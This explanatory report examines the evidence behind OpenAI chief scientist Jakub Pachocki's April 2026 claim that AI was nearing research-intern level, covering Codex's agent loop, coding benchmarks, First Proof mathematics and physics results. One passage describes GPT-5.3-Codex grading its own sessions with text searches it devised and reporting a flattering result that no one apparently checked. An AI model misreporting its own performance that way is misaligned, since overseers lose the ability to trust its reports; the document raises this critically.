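# The coding, math and physics results behind Jakub Pachocki's April 2026 claim that AI was nearing research-intern level

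## What is an AI "research intern", and when did OpenAI promise one?

An AI "research intern", as OpenAI uses the phrase, is an AI system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, mainly has its own research in mind, which includes writing the code, running the experiments and reading the results that go into the next AI model. The company announced the goal in October 2025 and set a deadline of September 2026. It did not publish this definition until *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post in which the company declared the goal met. Before then, descriptions of what the intern should be able to do came largely from one man's remarks.

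Jakub Pachocki, a former competitive programmer with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI in early 2017. He became chief scientist in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever left the post (OpenAI, 2024). On 9 April 2026, the podcast Unsupervised Learning published an interview with him, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). The host asked how he now felt about the September deadline. Pachocki answered that the spread of coding tools inside OpenAI was "a signal that something here is on track", and he also cited progress in mathematics, physics "and other fields". He had helped set the target, and he had access to unreleased models that his listeners could not see.

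### The October 2025 livestream

OpenAI made the promise on 28 October 2025, in an hour-long livestream with Pachocki, chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. It was easy to miss because the day's main news was the company's new corporate structure, and much of the audience wanted to talk about an older chat model, GPT-4o. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote the next day that Pachocki's "very specific prediction" had stood out to her.

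In *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Pachocki gave two dates, which he described as internal planning goals that OpenAI was unusually making public. By September 2026 the company wanted "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a great deal of computing power. By March 2028 it wanted a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he called a fully automated AI researcher.

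Pachocki extrapolated the dates from growth in models' "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. He put the time horizon of that autumn's models at about five hours and expected it to keep growing fast. As evidence, he said that models could match the best contestants at events such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. Contest results are weak evidence for a forecast about research, because a contest problem has an exact statement, a scoring rule and a solution that is known to exist.

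Both men warned that the dates were uncertain. Pachocki said that OpenAI might be "quite wrong" about them. Altman called the intern "plausible", said "we may be totally wrong", and recalled that the company had "set goals and missed them miserably before". He then wrote on X, "We may totally fail at this goal". In the same post, he said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Kellogg (2025) reproduced the post in *Bluesky Thread*, and its opening words, "Yesterday we did a livestream", date it to 29 October 2025. Altman therefore wrote the warning as part of the original announcement, more than five months before Pachocki's April interview, although it can look like an attempt to temper his chief scientist's claims when quoted beside a report of that interview.

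Altman also said OpenAI had named a goal of this kind because he thought the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) had become hugely overloaded. He found it more useful to commit to an automated researcher by a given month "and define what that means". On the livestream, though, OpenAI said only that the intern would speed up its researchers and need a lot of computing. It did not specify how large a task the intern should be able to handle or how its ability would be tested.

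### What the intern should be able to do

In March 2026, Heaven (2026), in the MIT Technology Review article *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, quoted Pachocki as saying that the company was looking for a system to which one could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days". If "a few days" means three eight-hour working days, that is 24 hours of skilled work, nearly five times the horizon he had claimed in October.

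In the same interview, Pachocki described how he used AI in his own work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he had until recently typed all his code by hand, without even autocomplete. He now let AI spend a weekend coding experiments that used to take him a week, but at the time he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

In April the podcast's host asked Pachocki how he would know that the intern had arrived. He said an intern differs from a full automated researcher in how long it works mostly on its own and how specific its instructions have to be. He did not expect a system in 2026 that people could simply tell to "go solve alignment", but he did expect one that could take a particular technical idea, such as "how to run this evaluation differently", and carry it out. He said OpenAI had the pieces for such a system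 and mostly needed to put them together.

An evaluation is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which a laboratory uses to compare models. Suppose a team tests two models on 200 programming problems, allowing one attempt at each, and a researcher asks the intern to find out whether the weaker model would catch up if both had ten attempts. The intern has to find the evaluation code, change the number of attempts, rewrite the scoring so that a problem counts as solved if any of the ten attempts works, start the runs, fix whatever crashes, and report the results in a table. This might take a day or several, depending on the state of the code. But the researcher has chosen the question and knows what form the answer should take, and she can check the work by reading the code changes and rerunning a few problems.

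"Solve alignment" has none of this. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, including in situations nobody trained them for. Researchers disagree about which approaches are promising and what would count as a solution, so a system given that instruction would first have to decide what to work on, and later whether its results meant anything, as a head of research does.

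Pachocki's two measures are related. He said elsewhere in the interview that even when someone has a perfectly well-specified mathematics problem that needs a year of work, what to do on the first day is still an open-ended question. The longer the task, the less an instruction can settle in advance, so an intern that moves from tasks of a few hours to tasks of a few days has to make more of the small choices that a supervisor would otherwise make. According to an edited transcript by The Transcript Desk, Pachocki also said that anyone who wants to build something larger with an intern-level system must still supervise it and bring the overall vision of which building blocks fit together.

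The host had asked how one would recognise an intern, and Pachocki explained how an intern falls short of a researcher. He did not say what separates an intern from a good coding tool, and he named no benchmark or success rate. His description would fit both a system that finishes a three-day task one time in five and one that finishes it nine times in ten, though a researcher would trust only the second with real work.

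### How such a system works

The system is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text, one fragment at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before it answers. Asked how many prime numbers lie between 80 and 100, a model without this training may simply give a number. A reasoning model writes out the candidates and rules out numbers such as 87 and 93, which are divisible by 3, and 91, which is 7 × 13, leaving three primes, 83, 89 and 97. Heaven dates the first reasoning models to 2024, credits Pachocki with a key role in their development, and reports that they now underlie all the major chatbots and agents.

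Developers produce this behaviour largely through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. If four of sixteen attempts at an equation reach the right answer, the kind of working found in those four becomes more likely next time. Developers don't have to write out a worked solution, but they do need a score they can trust, which is easy to get for an equation and hard for a research plan. Pachocki said in April that it is much easier to tell whether a model has solved a mathematics problem than whether it has written good software. For longer work, he said, the challenge was to teach models to judge partial progress, when there is no final answer yet to score.

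Test-time compute is the computing power that a model uses while it works on a problem, as opposed to the power used to train it. In the evaluation above, making ten attempts per problem instead of one takes roughly ten times the test-time compute with the same model. A longer chain of thought also uses more. Pachocki strongly emphasized test-time compute in the October livestream. He saw "orders and orders of magnitude" of room for growth, and argued that people should be willing to use entire data centers for problems as important as scientific breakthroughs. His first description of the intern also involved using a lot of computing to speed up researchers. What a model can do therefore depends partly on budget, and it may manage a task at a price that nobody would pay for routine work.

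A coding agent uses a model to read files, write and run code, check the results and continue until the task is done. OpenAI's coding agent is Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Code is a rival. Kellogg's thread includes an example from the week of the announcement. A developer who posts as xjdr wrote that Codex now ran most of their experiments, and attached a status report in which the agent was looking after 16 runs at once. Two long jobs had crashed, and the agent had traced the failure to a step in the code that rearranged data. This is one user's screenshot and doesn't show how often the agent succeeds, but it is the kind of work an intern does. Pachocki told Heaven that one could regard Codex as a very early version of the AI researcher. Doug Downey, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI with no connection to OpenAI, told Heaven that the success of coding agents was largely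 why people were excited about longer-running scientific work. He left open whether that success would carry over to other areas of science.

A model on its own can only produce text, so it needs a scaffold, also called a harness, to open files and run programs. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. When the model writes a request to run a test, the scaffold runs it and returns any error message as text for the model to respond to. A scaffold can also start twenty copies of the model on one problem, save notes between sessions, or have a second model look for mistakes in the first one's answer. The same model can therefore perform very differently depending on whether it answers a single prompt or works inside a scaffold that allows it dozens of tries and a way to check them. In April Pachocki expected scaffolds to become general enough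 to serve many fields, and he thought Codex was already "pretty good" for things beyond coding.

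## Which results did Pachocki point to in April 2026?

The interview appears to have been recorded in about March 2026, some weeks before the podcast came out on 9 April, so Pachocki was probably talking about results that OpenAI had by the end of March, including any it had not yet published. Jacob Effron, who hosts Unsupervised Learning for the venture capital firm Redpoint, opened with the two dates from the livestream and remarked that four months had passed since the announcement and that September was "six months from now". He also asked about a recent project in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later left, had AI models improve some of his own much smaller ones. This was probably AutoResearch, which Karpathy discussed on another podcast on 20 March, according to Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI* (2026). CEOInterviews'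 *Jakub Pachocki*, a profile on a site that publishes interview transcripts, also dates the interview to March.

### His answer about September

Pachocki's reply in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* lasted a little over a minute. He started with the "explosive growth of coding tools" and said that OpenAI now used Codex "for the majority of actual coding". He gave no percentage, and it's unclear whether he meant a majority of lines of code, finished changes or programmers. Coding was the part of his answer that he called a signal. He then called progress in research mathematics another interesting update, and mentioned physics and "other fields" in one short sentence, without an example.

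Pachocki then argued for the September date. He said the mathematics and physics results showed an ability "to provide insight", which he wanted to combine with access to infrastructure, more test-time compute and a "very strong improvement in general intelligence". He said Codex was already using extra test-time compute, and he expected the improvement in general intelligence "over the next couple of months".

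Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training problems came in a different order. Another model that is good at mathematics might explain why the order should matter, and might even work out the size of the effect in a simplified case. To test the idea, someone has to change the training code, get time on a cluster, start runs with the old and new orderings, and notice when one crashes. A model that can only exchange messages with the researcher can't run this experiment, but a coding agent with access to the company's code and machines can. More test-time compute lets the agent think longer about the idea and make more attempts at the code.

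Pachocki returned to infrastructure later, when Effron asked why models still failed at long tasks. He said part of the work was the "very pragmatic" matter of whether the models could reach all the files, context and infrastructure they needed. The other part was getting them to judge their own progress.

OpenAI had evidence of insight from mathematics and physics and evidence of practical work from Codex, and it expected to combine the two abilities by September. Pachocki didn't describe a case in which one system had supplied both the idea and the experiments for a research question. When Effron brought up Karpathy's project, which comes closer to that, Pachocki agreed that it was "in the spirit" of what OpenAI had in mind and said he expected a fairly continuous evolution from Codex. His confidence about September also depended partly on his forecast for a model that was still to come.

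### Matching his remarks to results

Codex was the only system he named in that answer. The math results have to be taken from later parts of the conversation, and the physics results mostly from what OpenAI had published by then.

Effron also asked how progress in mathematics and physics bore on AI research, and Pachocki talked almost entirely about mathematics. He said it had served OpenAI mainly as a "north star", because solutions stay easy to judge however hard the problems get. For years the models failed at simple problems, and once they could solve those, they still failed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for school pupils, so the company always knew what to work on. He said that models had now reached the milestones OpenAI had been aiming for: gold-medal level at the IMO, "solving IMO problem six", and progress into research mathematics. He also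 thought that skill in mathematics carried over to AI research to some degree, but said that OpenAI was changing its north stars and now cared more about whether its next models would be useful in the real world, including in research.

The gold medal matches a result from July 2025, when OpenAI announced, in a statement the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, that an experimental model had earned 35 of 42 points at that year's Olympiad. The model solved five of the six problems and missed Problem 6. Pachocki's "problem six" must therefore be a later success on the same problem or a success on another year's sixth problem, which is often the hardest on the paper. He gave no year or model, so his remark isn't enough to identify the result.

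Effron brought up First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems that mathematicians had released in February 2026 to test AI systems. In the transcript published in Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Pachocki said the challenge arrived without warning, with about a week to answer it, while OpenAI had a promising model in training. James Lee, one of the people in charge of that training, started prompting the model by hand. On a problem from the field of Pachocki's own doctorate, Pachocki watched the model come up with ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to have in a week or two. It reminded him of watching OpenAI's earlier program for the video game Dota 2, which could go on playing interesting games forever. He said the experience made him feel more urgency.

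This is the most specific evidence in the interview, and Pachocki was qualified to judge it. But he was estimating how long he would have needed to come up with the ideas, not a finished proof, and he did not tell Effron that he had tried the problem himself. He said OpenAI had to seek out experts in the particular fields to learn whether the proofs were correct. Effron recalled that the organizers had likened the AI solutions to 19th-century mathematics, heavy on computation. This didn't trouble Pachocki, since a model can produce far more reasoning in a short time than a person can. He also thought that on at least one problem the model's proof was much shorter than the intended one.

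He didn't say which problem came from his field. The blogger dsebastien says Pachocki's doctoral work was on graph algorithms and numerical linear algebra. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), posted on 20 February, Lee wrote that the team was particularly pleased with the model's solutions to problems 6 and 4, which came from fields "familiar to many of us". Problem 4 is about polynomials. Problem 6 fits Pachocki's doctoral work better because it concerns graphs (networks of points joined by lines) and the Laplacian matrices that represent them, which are standard tools in the design of fast graph algorithms. Problem 10 is also possible, because it asks for an efficient way to solve a large system of linear equations, but Lee did not include it among the problems from familiar fields.

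Pachocki's only mention of physics is a short one in the September answer. The same OpenAI post is the best guide to what he meant, because it appeared only weeks before the recording and lists the earlier science results that the company's First Proof work built on. After the Olympiad medal and a November 2025 collection of case studies with GPT-5, the list ends with a physics collaboration. GPT-5.2 had proposed a formula for a scattering amplitude of gluons, the particles that hold quarks together inside protons. (Physicists use scattering amplitudes to compute the probability that particles interact in a given way.) An internal model then proved the formula, and the human authors verified it. Elsewhere in the interview, Pachocki mentioned "bigger papers" written in collaboration with scientists, and the gluon paper fits that description too.

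The list doesn't include OpenAI's related paper on gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. Counting that paper among the physics results he meant is reasonable because it continues the same line of work, but the evidence is thinner. "Other fields" could cover almost anything in the GPT-5 case studies, which also dealt with biology. Effron mentioned laboratory work "with GKO", probably a mistranscription of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. Pachocki answered with general remarks about how laboratories would adapt.

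| How firm is the match? | Result | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|
| Named by Pachocki | Codex doing most of OpenAI's coding | His answer about September |
| Named by Pachocki | Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | His list of milestones; matches OpenAI's July 2025 announcement |
| Named by Pachocki | Olympiad problem 6 | The same list, without a year or a model |
| Named by Pachocki | First Proof | Effron raised it and Pachocki described it at length |
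| Identifiable from context | The First Proof problem from his doctoral field, probably problem 6 | His doctoral subject and Lee's remark in OpenAI's February post |
| Inferred | The gluon paper | "Physics"; the latest result listed in OpenAI's February post |
| Inferred | The graviton paper | "Physics"; related to the gluon paper but missing from that list |
| Inferred | GPT-5 case studies in biology and elsewhere | "Other fields" |

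### Which model had the "minor" ideas?

Effron also asked Pachocki which milestones still mattered to him. Pachocki said the focus was now on research, and whether a model can discover new things and carry out a research problem over a longer period. He added that OpenAI had already got some "minor" but "quite impactful" ideas from one of its models. This would be direct evidence of AI contributing to AI research, but the published transcripts differ on which model he named. The CEOInterviews transcript and Chiang's both have "GPT 5.2 Pro", while The Transcript Desk's copyedited version has "GPT-4.5 Pro".

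GPT-5.2 Pro fits the dates. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT-5.2* (2025), posted on 11 December, about three months before the recording, presented it as one of the company's two strongest models for science and mathematics. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 and was not a reasoning model, and OpenAI never released a "GPT-4.5 Pro". The agreement between two transcripts adds only a little evidence, because both may come from the same automatic captions.

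In The Transcript Desk's version, Pachocki credits the ideas to "internal models", which sounds like he means models that outsiders couldn't use. In the other two transcripts, he says ideas had come from "even" GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that OpenAI's customers could already pay for. The "even" suggests that he regarded it as a modest example compared with what OpenAI had in training. He described none of the ideas, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they were impactful.

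The Transcript Desk's editing also makes Pachocki sound surer of himself elsewhere in the interview, so the rougher transcripts are safer to quote. It changes "a signal that something here is on track" to a "clear signal that we are on track". In the rougher transcripts, he expects general intelligence to improve in the coming months. In the edited text, he says existing capabilities already point to that improvement, and he expects it to continue. The edited text omits the gold medal from his list of milestones. It also separates the ideas that took the model an hour from the problem in his own field, so he seems to be describing something he had seen the model do more generally.

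### The press version

Business Insider reported the interview on 10 April, and other outlets repeated its account. *OpenAI chief scientist says that the company is getting closer*, a telecomlive.in article that credits Business Insider, reports that OpenAI is "nearing one of its milestone goals". According to the article, he saw "breakthroughs" in programming, mathematics and physics as evidence that AI was coming closer to doing difficult technical work with less human oversight. His sentence about the signal follows immediately in the article.

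The press version is fair in outline, because Pachocki did use all three fields to support the September date. But "breakthroughs" was Effron's word for the mathematics. Pachocki spoke of growth, progress and results, and said OpenAI was "still very much planning for" the target. The placement of the quotation changes his meaning more than that word does. In the interview, he called the spread of Codex a signal before turning to mathematics and physics. In the press version, the sentence seems to cover all three, so physics, which he mentioned in passing, looks like evidence as strong as a change in how the whole company writes software. The part about less human oversight resembles his answer about what would separate an intern from a full researcher, which concerned future systems.

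### What he conceded

Pachocki was more guarded than these reports suggest. He said the pieces of an AI research intern still had to be put together, and that the contribution of the models' own research ideas was "still very very small compared to where I expect it to be". When Effron asked whether recent results had disproved the complaint that language models only match patterns, Pachocki said he thought they were starting to. But he called the advances minor and "not huge things", with a small idea here or there.

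Pachocki defended the models by comparing them with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated the best human Go players, and OpenAI's Dota-playing program, both of which found new strategies in their games. He acknowledged that an opponent with the right strategy could beat either program, and he seems to have expected today's models to have weaknesses for some time as well. The comparison supports his claim that a machine can discover something new, but those weaknesses also give a supervisor a reason to keep checking its work.

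Asked in March what would change for developers over the next three to six months, he said OpenAI was "not very far" from models that could work autonomously for a couple of days, which suggests he did not think they could do so yet. A model's running time differs from the time a person would need for the same task. In his First Proof story, the model took an hour to do what would have taken him a week or two. Faster thinking shortens the work on a proof, but an experiment in AI research may include a training run that takes two days however capable the system in charge of it is. That system has to be able to return to the run, notice that something has gone wrong on the second night, and fix it without a person.

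## What could OpenAI's coding agents do by April 2026?

By April 2026, a developer could give Codex a task in plain English, leave it for hours, and come back to a set of code changes and a log of the tests it had run. People used Codex through a command-line program, a cloud service, an extension for code editors or, from February, a desktop app, all of which ran on the same harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that harness step by step. Bolin is on OpenAI's technical staff, and outsiders can compare his account with the code because the command-line version is open source.

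### One job from start to finish

The researcher who wants her evaluation of 200 programming problems to allow ten attempts at each instead of one might give the job to Codex. Before the model receives her request, the harness adds general instructions, a list of tools the model may ask for, the folders in which it may change files, and any standing instructions her team has saved. Together with her request, these make up the prompt. The most important tool is the shell, which lets the model run commands that a person would type into a terminal. Another tool keeps a running plan, and a third searches the web.

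The prompt does not yet contain any of the researcher's code, so the model's first output is a request to list the files in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The next request might be to search for the word "score" and open the file where it appears. With that file in the prompt, the model writes a plan (raise the number of attempts, rewrite the scoring, run the tests), edits the code and starts a trial run on five problems.

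The trial crashes because the scoring function was written to take one answer per problem and now receives a list of ten. The harness passes the error message, which includes the line that failed, back to the model like any other output. The model edits that line and tries again. After two or three rounds the trial works, and the model runs the project's existing tests to check whether the change has broken anything else. Then it writes a short summary of what it did. Because this message contains no request for a tool, the harness ends the job and returns control to the researcher.

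The loop Bolin describes has no separate step to check that the work is correct. If the new scoring code counted an attempt that ran out of time as a success, the program would run, the old tests might well pass, and every score would come out too high. The researcher would find out only by reading the changed lines or checking some of the problems by hand. In *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025), OpenAI told developers to review the agent's work before using it, and said that Codex could review code alongside human reviewers but should not replace them.

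### How a job can last for hours

The Codex agent that OpenAI released in the spring of 2025 worked alone for up to 30 minutes, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, a podcast interview with two of the agent's developers. By November, OpenAI had seen a newer model work on single tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. OpenAI didn't say how many such runs it had tried or how many had failed.

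Long jobs are difficult partly because the prompt keeps growing. Every file the model opens and every error it receives stays in the prompt, and the harness sends all of it back at each step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model works with. The 200th request then contains 200,000 tokens, and over the whole job the model has received 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million, nearly all of them repeated. OpenAI's servers can therefore store their work on the unchanged beginning of a prompt and process only the new part, so the computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square. This works only when the beginning is exactly the same. Bolin recalled a bug that listed some of Codex's tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented the servers from reusing the stored work.

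Caching saves computing power, but it doesn't make room in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. With the 272,000-token window that was standard in Codex by March 2026, the job above would run out of space after about 270 steps. Codex deals with this through compaction. When the conversation passes a set length, the system replaces it with a much shorter version, and the agent continues from there. In an early version, the user had to type a command to make the model summarize its work. By January 2026 compaction was automatic, and part of the shortened record was encrypted, so users couldn't read all of it.

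Compaction discards information. An agent might find in the first hour that a faster scoring method gives wrong answers, then try the method again in the fifth hour because the condensed record left out that finding. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by training GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its November model, to work across several context windows in a row.

More test-time compute also helps. Codex users can choose how much reasoning the model does before each action, and in November OpenAI added an "xhigh" (extra high) setting. The gain can be small. Willison noted that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76.5% on one software benchmark at "high" and 77.9% at "xhigh". OpenAI recommended the medium setting for most daily work but ran its published tests at xhigh, so its published scores came from a slower and more expensive Codex than most people were using.

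A researcher can also run several agents at once. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* presented the desktop program as a way to manage them. Each agent works on its own copy of the code, so three agents can try three versions of a scoring method without overwriting one another's files. Agents can also run on a schedule and leave their results in a queue for someone to review. OpenAI said it used this feature for daily chores such as sorting bug reports and summarizing failed tests. It had also written hundreds of reusable sets of instructions for its own teams, including some for running evaluations and "babysitting training runs".

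OpenAI's main demonstration of Codex on long jobs was a racing game with eight tracks, which Codex built using more than 7 million tokens and "just one initial user prompt". But OpenAI then kept sending it further prompts, picked at random from a list of ten. One was an instruction to play the game, find missing features, add a few and fix any bugs it noticed. The agent therefore kept working partly because of these prompts. Generic prompts work well for a game, because there is always another feature to add. They would be less useful to an agent that had to decide, after an ambiguous result, whether to repeat its experiment, change it or stop.

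### The releases from November to March

OpenAI's models did well in programming contests before they were much use on ordinary software. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that this was because the models had never seen a real company's messy code. Around mid-2025, he said, OpenAI assigned a team to this problem and built training environments that imitated real software engineering, including interruptions. He also said that progress no longer depended only on the model, because the harness determines what information the model gets and what it can do.

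OpenAI then released four models and an app in less than four months.

| Date | Release | Main change | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Training for work across several context windows | No score in the announcement | 58.1% |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Newer base model; better at large code changes | 56.4% | 64.0% |
| 2 February 2026 | Codex app | One place to manage parallel agents | Not a model | Not a model |
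| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding and general professional skills in one model; 25% faster | 56.8% | 77.3% |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Codex's coding skills in OpenAI's main model; up to 1 million tokens of context | 57.7% | 75.1% |

SWE-Bench Pro gives the model a code repository and a realistic software task, which the model must solve by changing the code. The tasks cover four programming languages. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests what an agent can do from a command line, such as compiling code, setting up a server or training a model. It is closer to the practical side of an AI experiment, though someone else still chooses the goal of each task.

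The November announcement reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. Its fix must pass hidden tests, some of which check that the bug is gone and others that everything else still works.

Three months later OpenAI abandoned the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the problems were faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.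 The faulty problems made up about 16% of the whole set, so a model without inside information was unlikely to score much above 84%.

The bugs and their repairs had been public for years, so the models' training data included some of them. GPT-5.2 could reproduce one repair almost exactly from a snippet of the problem description, and OpenAI found similar signs of memorization in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Faulty tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them, so a score of 77.9% is hard to interpret. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It found some contamination there too, but less, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

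Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose slowly that winter. ITPro's *OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex is its most advanced agentic coding model yet* lists 50.8% for GPT-5.1, 55.6% for GPT-5.2 and 56.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, so the extra tuning for coding added less than one percentage point. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 together added another 1.3 points. Terminal-Bench scores rose much faster, from 58.1% to 77.3% in eleven weeks. Pachocki used "explosive growth" to describe the tools, and their use grew far faster than the models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro.

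OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (2025) includes a case that illustrates day-to-day work better than the scores do. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer at Privy, wanted to use the November model to study a recently discovered flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. He first asked it to find the flaw from the published repair, then tried many more prompts, but none of this worked. He made progress when he led the agent through the routine a security engineer would follow: set up a test copy, think about where an attacker could get in, and bombard those places with malformed input. The software behaved in unexpected ways, which led within a week to the discovery of previously unknown vulnerabilities. The agent got new results only after an expert guided it through the method, which is close to how Pachocki described working with an intern.

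OpenAI launched the Codex app next. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*, linked the launch to growing competition from Anthropic's Claude Code. Three days after the launch, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which users could redirect mid-task without making it start over.

GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March (The Next Web, *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks*, 2026). It was the first of OpenAI's main reasoning models to include the coding skills of the Codex line, so the model people used for science or writing could now also do most of what a specialized coding model did. It scored slightly lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench.

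Another result in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* bears on long jobs. It comes from OSWorld-Verified, a test in which an agent uses a desktop computer by looking at screenshots. OpenAI reported a score of 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, then revised it to 74.0% in March after a new setting let the model see the screenshots at their original resolution. The model gained more than nine points without further training, which supports Brockman's remark about the harness.

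The other result is from Graphwalks, which tests whether a model can trace connections through a large network described in its prompt. On one type of question, GPT-5.4 scored 93.0% with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, but 21.4% with prompts of between 256,000 and a million tokens. An agent could therefore fit a huge amount of text in its million-token window and still fail to connect the parts, so compaction remained important.

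### Did GPT-5.3-Codex help to create itself?

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) described the model as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". This was OpenAI's boldest claim that winter about AI doing AI research, and it came two months before the podcast with Pachocki appeared. The model helped create itself in the sense that OpenAI's staff used early versions, saved during training, to help them train and release later ones.

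The company said researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run and to track patterns as it progressed. Codex also proposed fixes and built small applications that let people compare the new model's behavior with that of older ones. Engineers used it to improve the harness and to find out why prompt caching was failing too often. The company also said that during the launch, the model added and removed GPUs as the number of users changed.

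These jobs are useful, and a laboratory can't train a large model without someone doing them. But OpenAI didn't say that Codex had designed the training method, chosen the data or decided what the new model should be good at. The fixes Codex proposed come closest to that kind of work, but the company described none of them. It also spoke of "powerful acceleration" without giving a number. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) objected to headlines saying Codex had built itself, and pointed out that some ordinary software companies were already using agents to manage deployments, debug and handle test results. That objection seems right, because the evidence supports the claim that Codex helped build its successor in roughly the way a good engineer on the support team would.

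One of OpenAI's examples looks like an intern's work, because a researcher supplied the question and the agent chose a method and carried it out. The researcher wanted to know how much more the new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, got done each time a user gave it an instruction. GPT-5.3-Codex devised several simple text searches to estimate how often users sounded pleased or annoyed, how often the agent had asked for clarification, and how much progress it had made. It ran them over all the session logs and concluded in a report that people were happier with the new model and that it made more progress per instruction.

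A careful supervisor would want to check that. A text search that counts "great" as praise will also count "great, now it's broken". The agent was also evaluating its own performance with measures it had devised, and the result was flattering. She might need an afternoon to read a hundred of the conversations herself and see whether the searches had sorted them correctly. OpenAI didn't say whether anyone had done this.

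### How OpenAI's own staff used Codex

Pachocki said on the podcast that Codex did the "majority" of OpenAI's coding, and he gave more detail in a March interview with MIT Technology Review. "Nobody really edits code all the time anymore," he said, as quoted in Hvylya's *Nobody really edits code anymore*. "Instead, you manage a group of Codex agents." The two statements are compatible, even though "nobody" is stronger than "majority", because "all the time" allows for some editing by hand. For example, a programmer who writes two changes by hand and leaves eight to agents fits both descriptions.

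Pachocki had been old-fashioned about coding. He wrote in Vim, a text editor operated entirely from the keyboard, and called himself "very pedantic" about it. Models now did a week of his coding in a weekend, and The Decoder quotes him as saying of them, "That's hard to argue with." He also said that how useful such tools are depends on the person and the task.

If his week had five working days, the code was ready in two days instead of five. He didn't say how much of his own time this saved. The saving could be much larger, since he didn't need to watch the agent work, or much smaller, if he then spent days checking the code. His refusal to let AI "design the whole thing" limits the claim further. Experiments suit an agent because they are fairly self-contained and a mistake may waste only one run. A poor system design can cause trouble for years, and the tests an agent relies on may not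 catch it.

Other OpenAI researchers went further than he did. Karel D'Oosterlinck wrote that he had spent $10,000 to automate his research with Codex, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 6 February. His agent searched the company's Slack channels for discussions relevant to an experiment, found colleagues' unfinished code, took the useful parts and wrote notes with links to its sources. It then set up the experiment and chose many of its hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model trains. D'Oosterlinck said he "couldn't possibly make" these choices himself without much more effort. The agent saved him that effort, but this also means that he would have found it hard to tell whether the choices were good, although the links in the notes gave him somewhere to start.

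OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes a smaller use by another researcher, Aidan McLaughlin. He asks Codex to build interactive charts so he can check his ideas about what the company's training data contains. The code wouldn't need to be elegant or to last, since he could throw a chart away once he had seen what he wanted.

The only figures from that winter on use inside OpenAI date from November, when the company said that 95% of its engineers used Codex every week and completed about 70% more pull requests than before they adopted it. (A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues can review before it joins the main code.) The first figure would include an engineer who used Codex only once a week. OpenAI didn't explain how it had calculated the second, or say how the number of pull requests would have changed without Codex.

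OpenAI said in December that use of Codex outside the company had risen more than twentyfold since August, and in February that it had doubled since mid-December. If both statements refer to the same measure, use rose about fortyfold in six months. More than a million developers had used Codex in the month before the app came out. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers had been running more experiments per person as Codex use spread.

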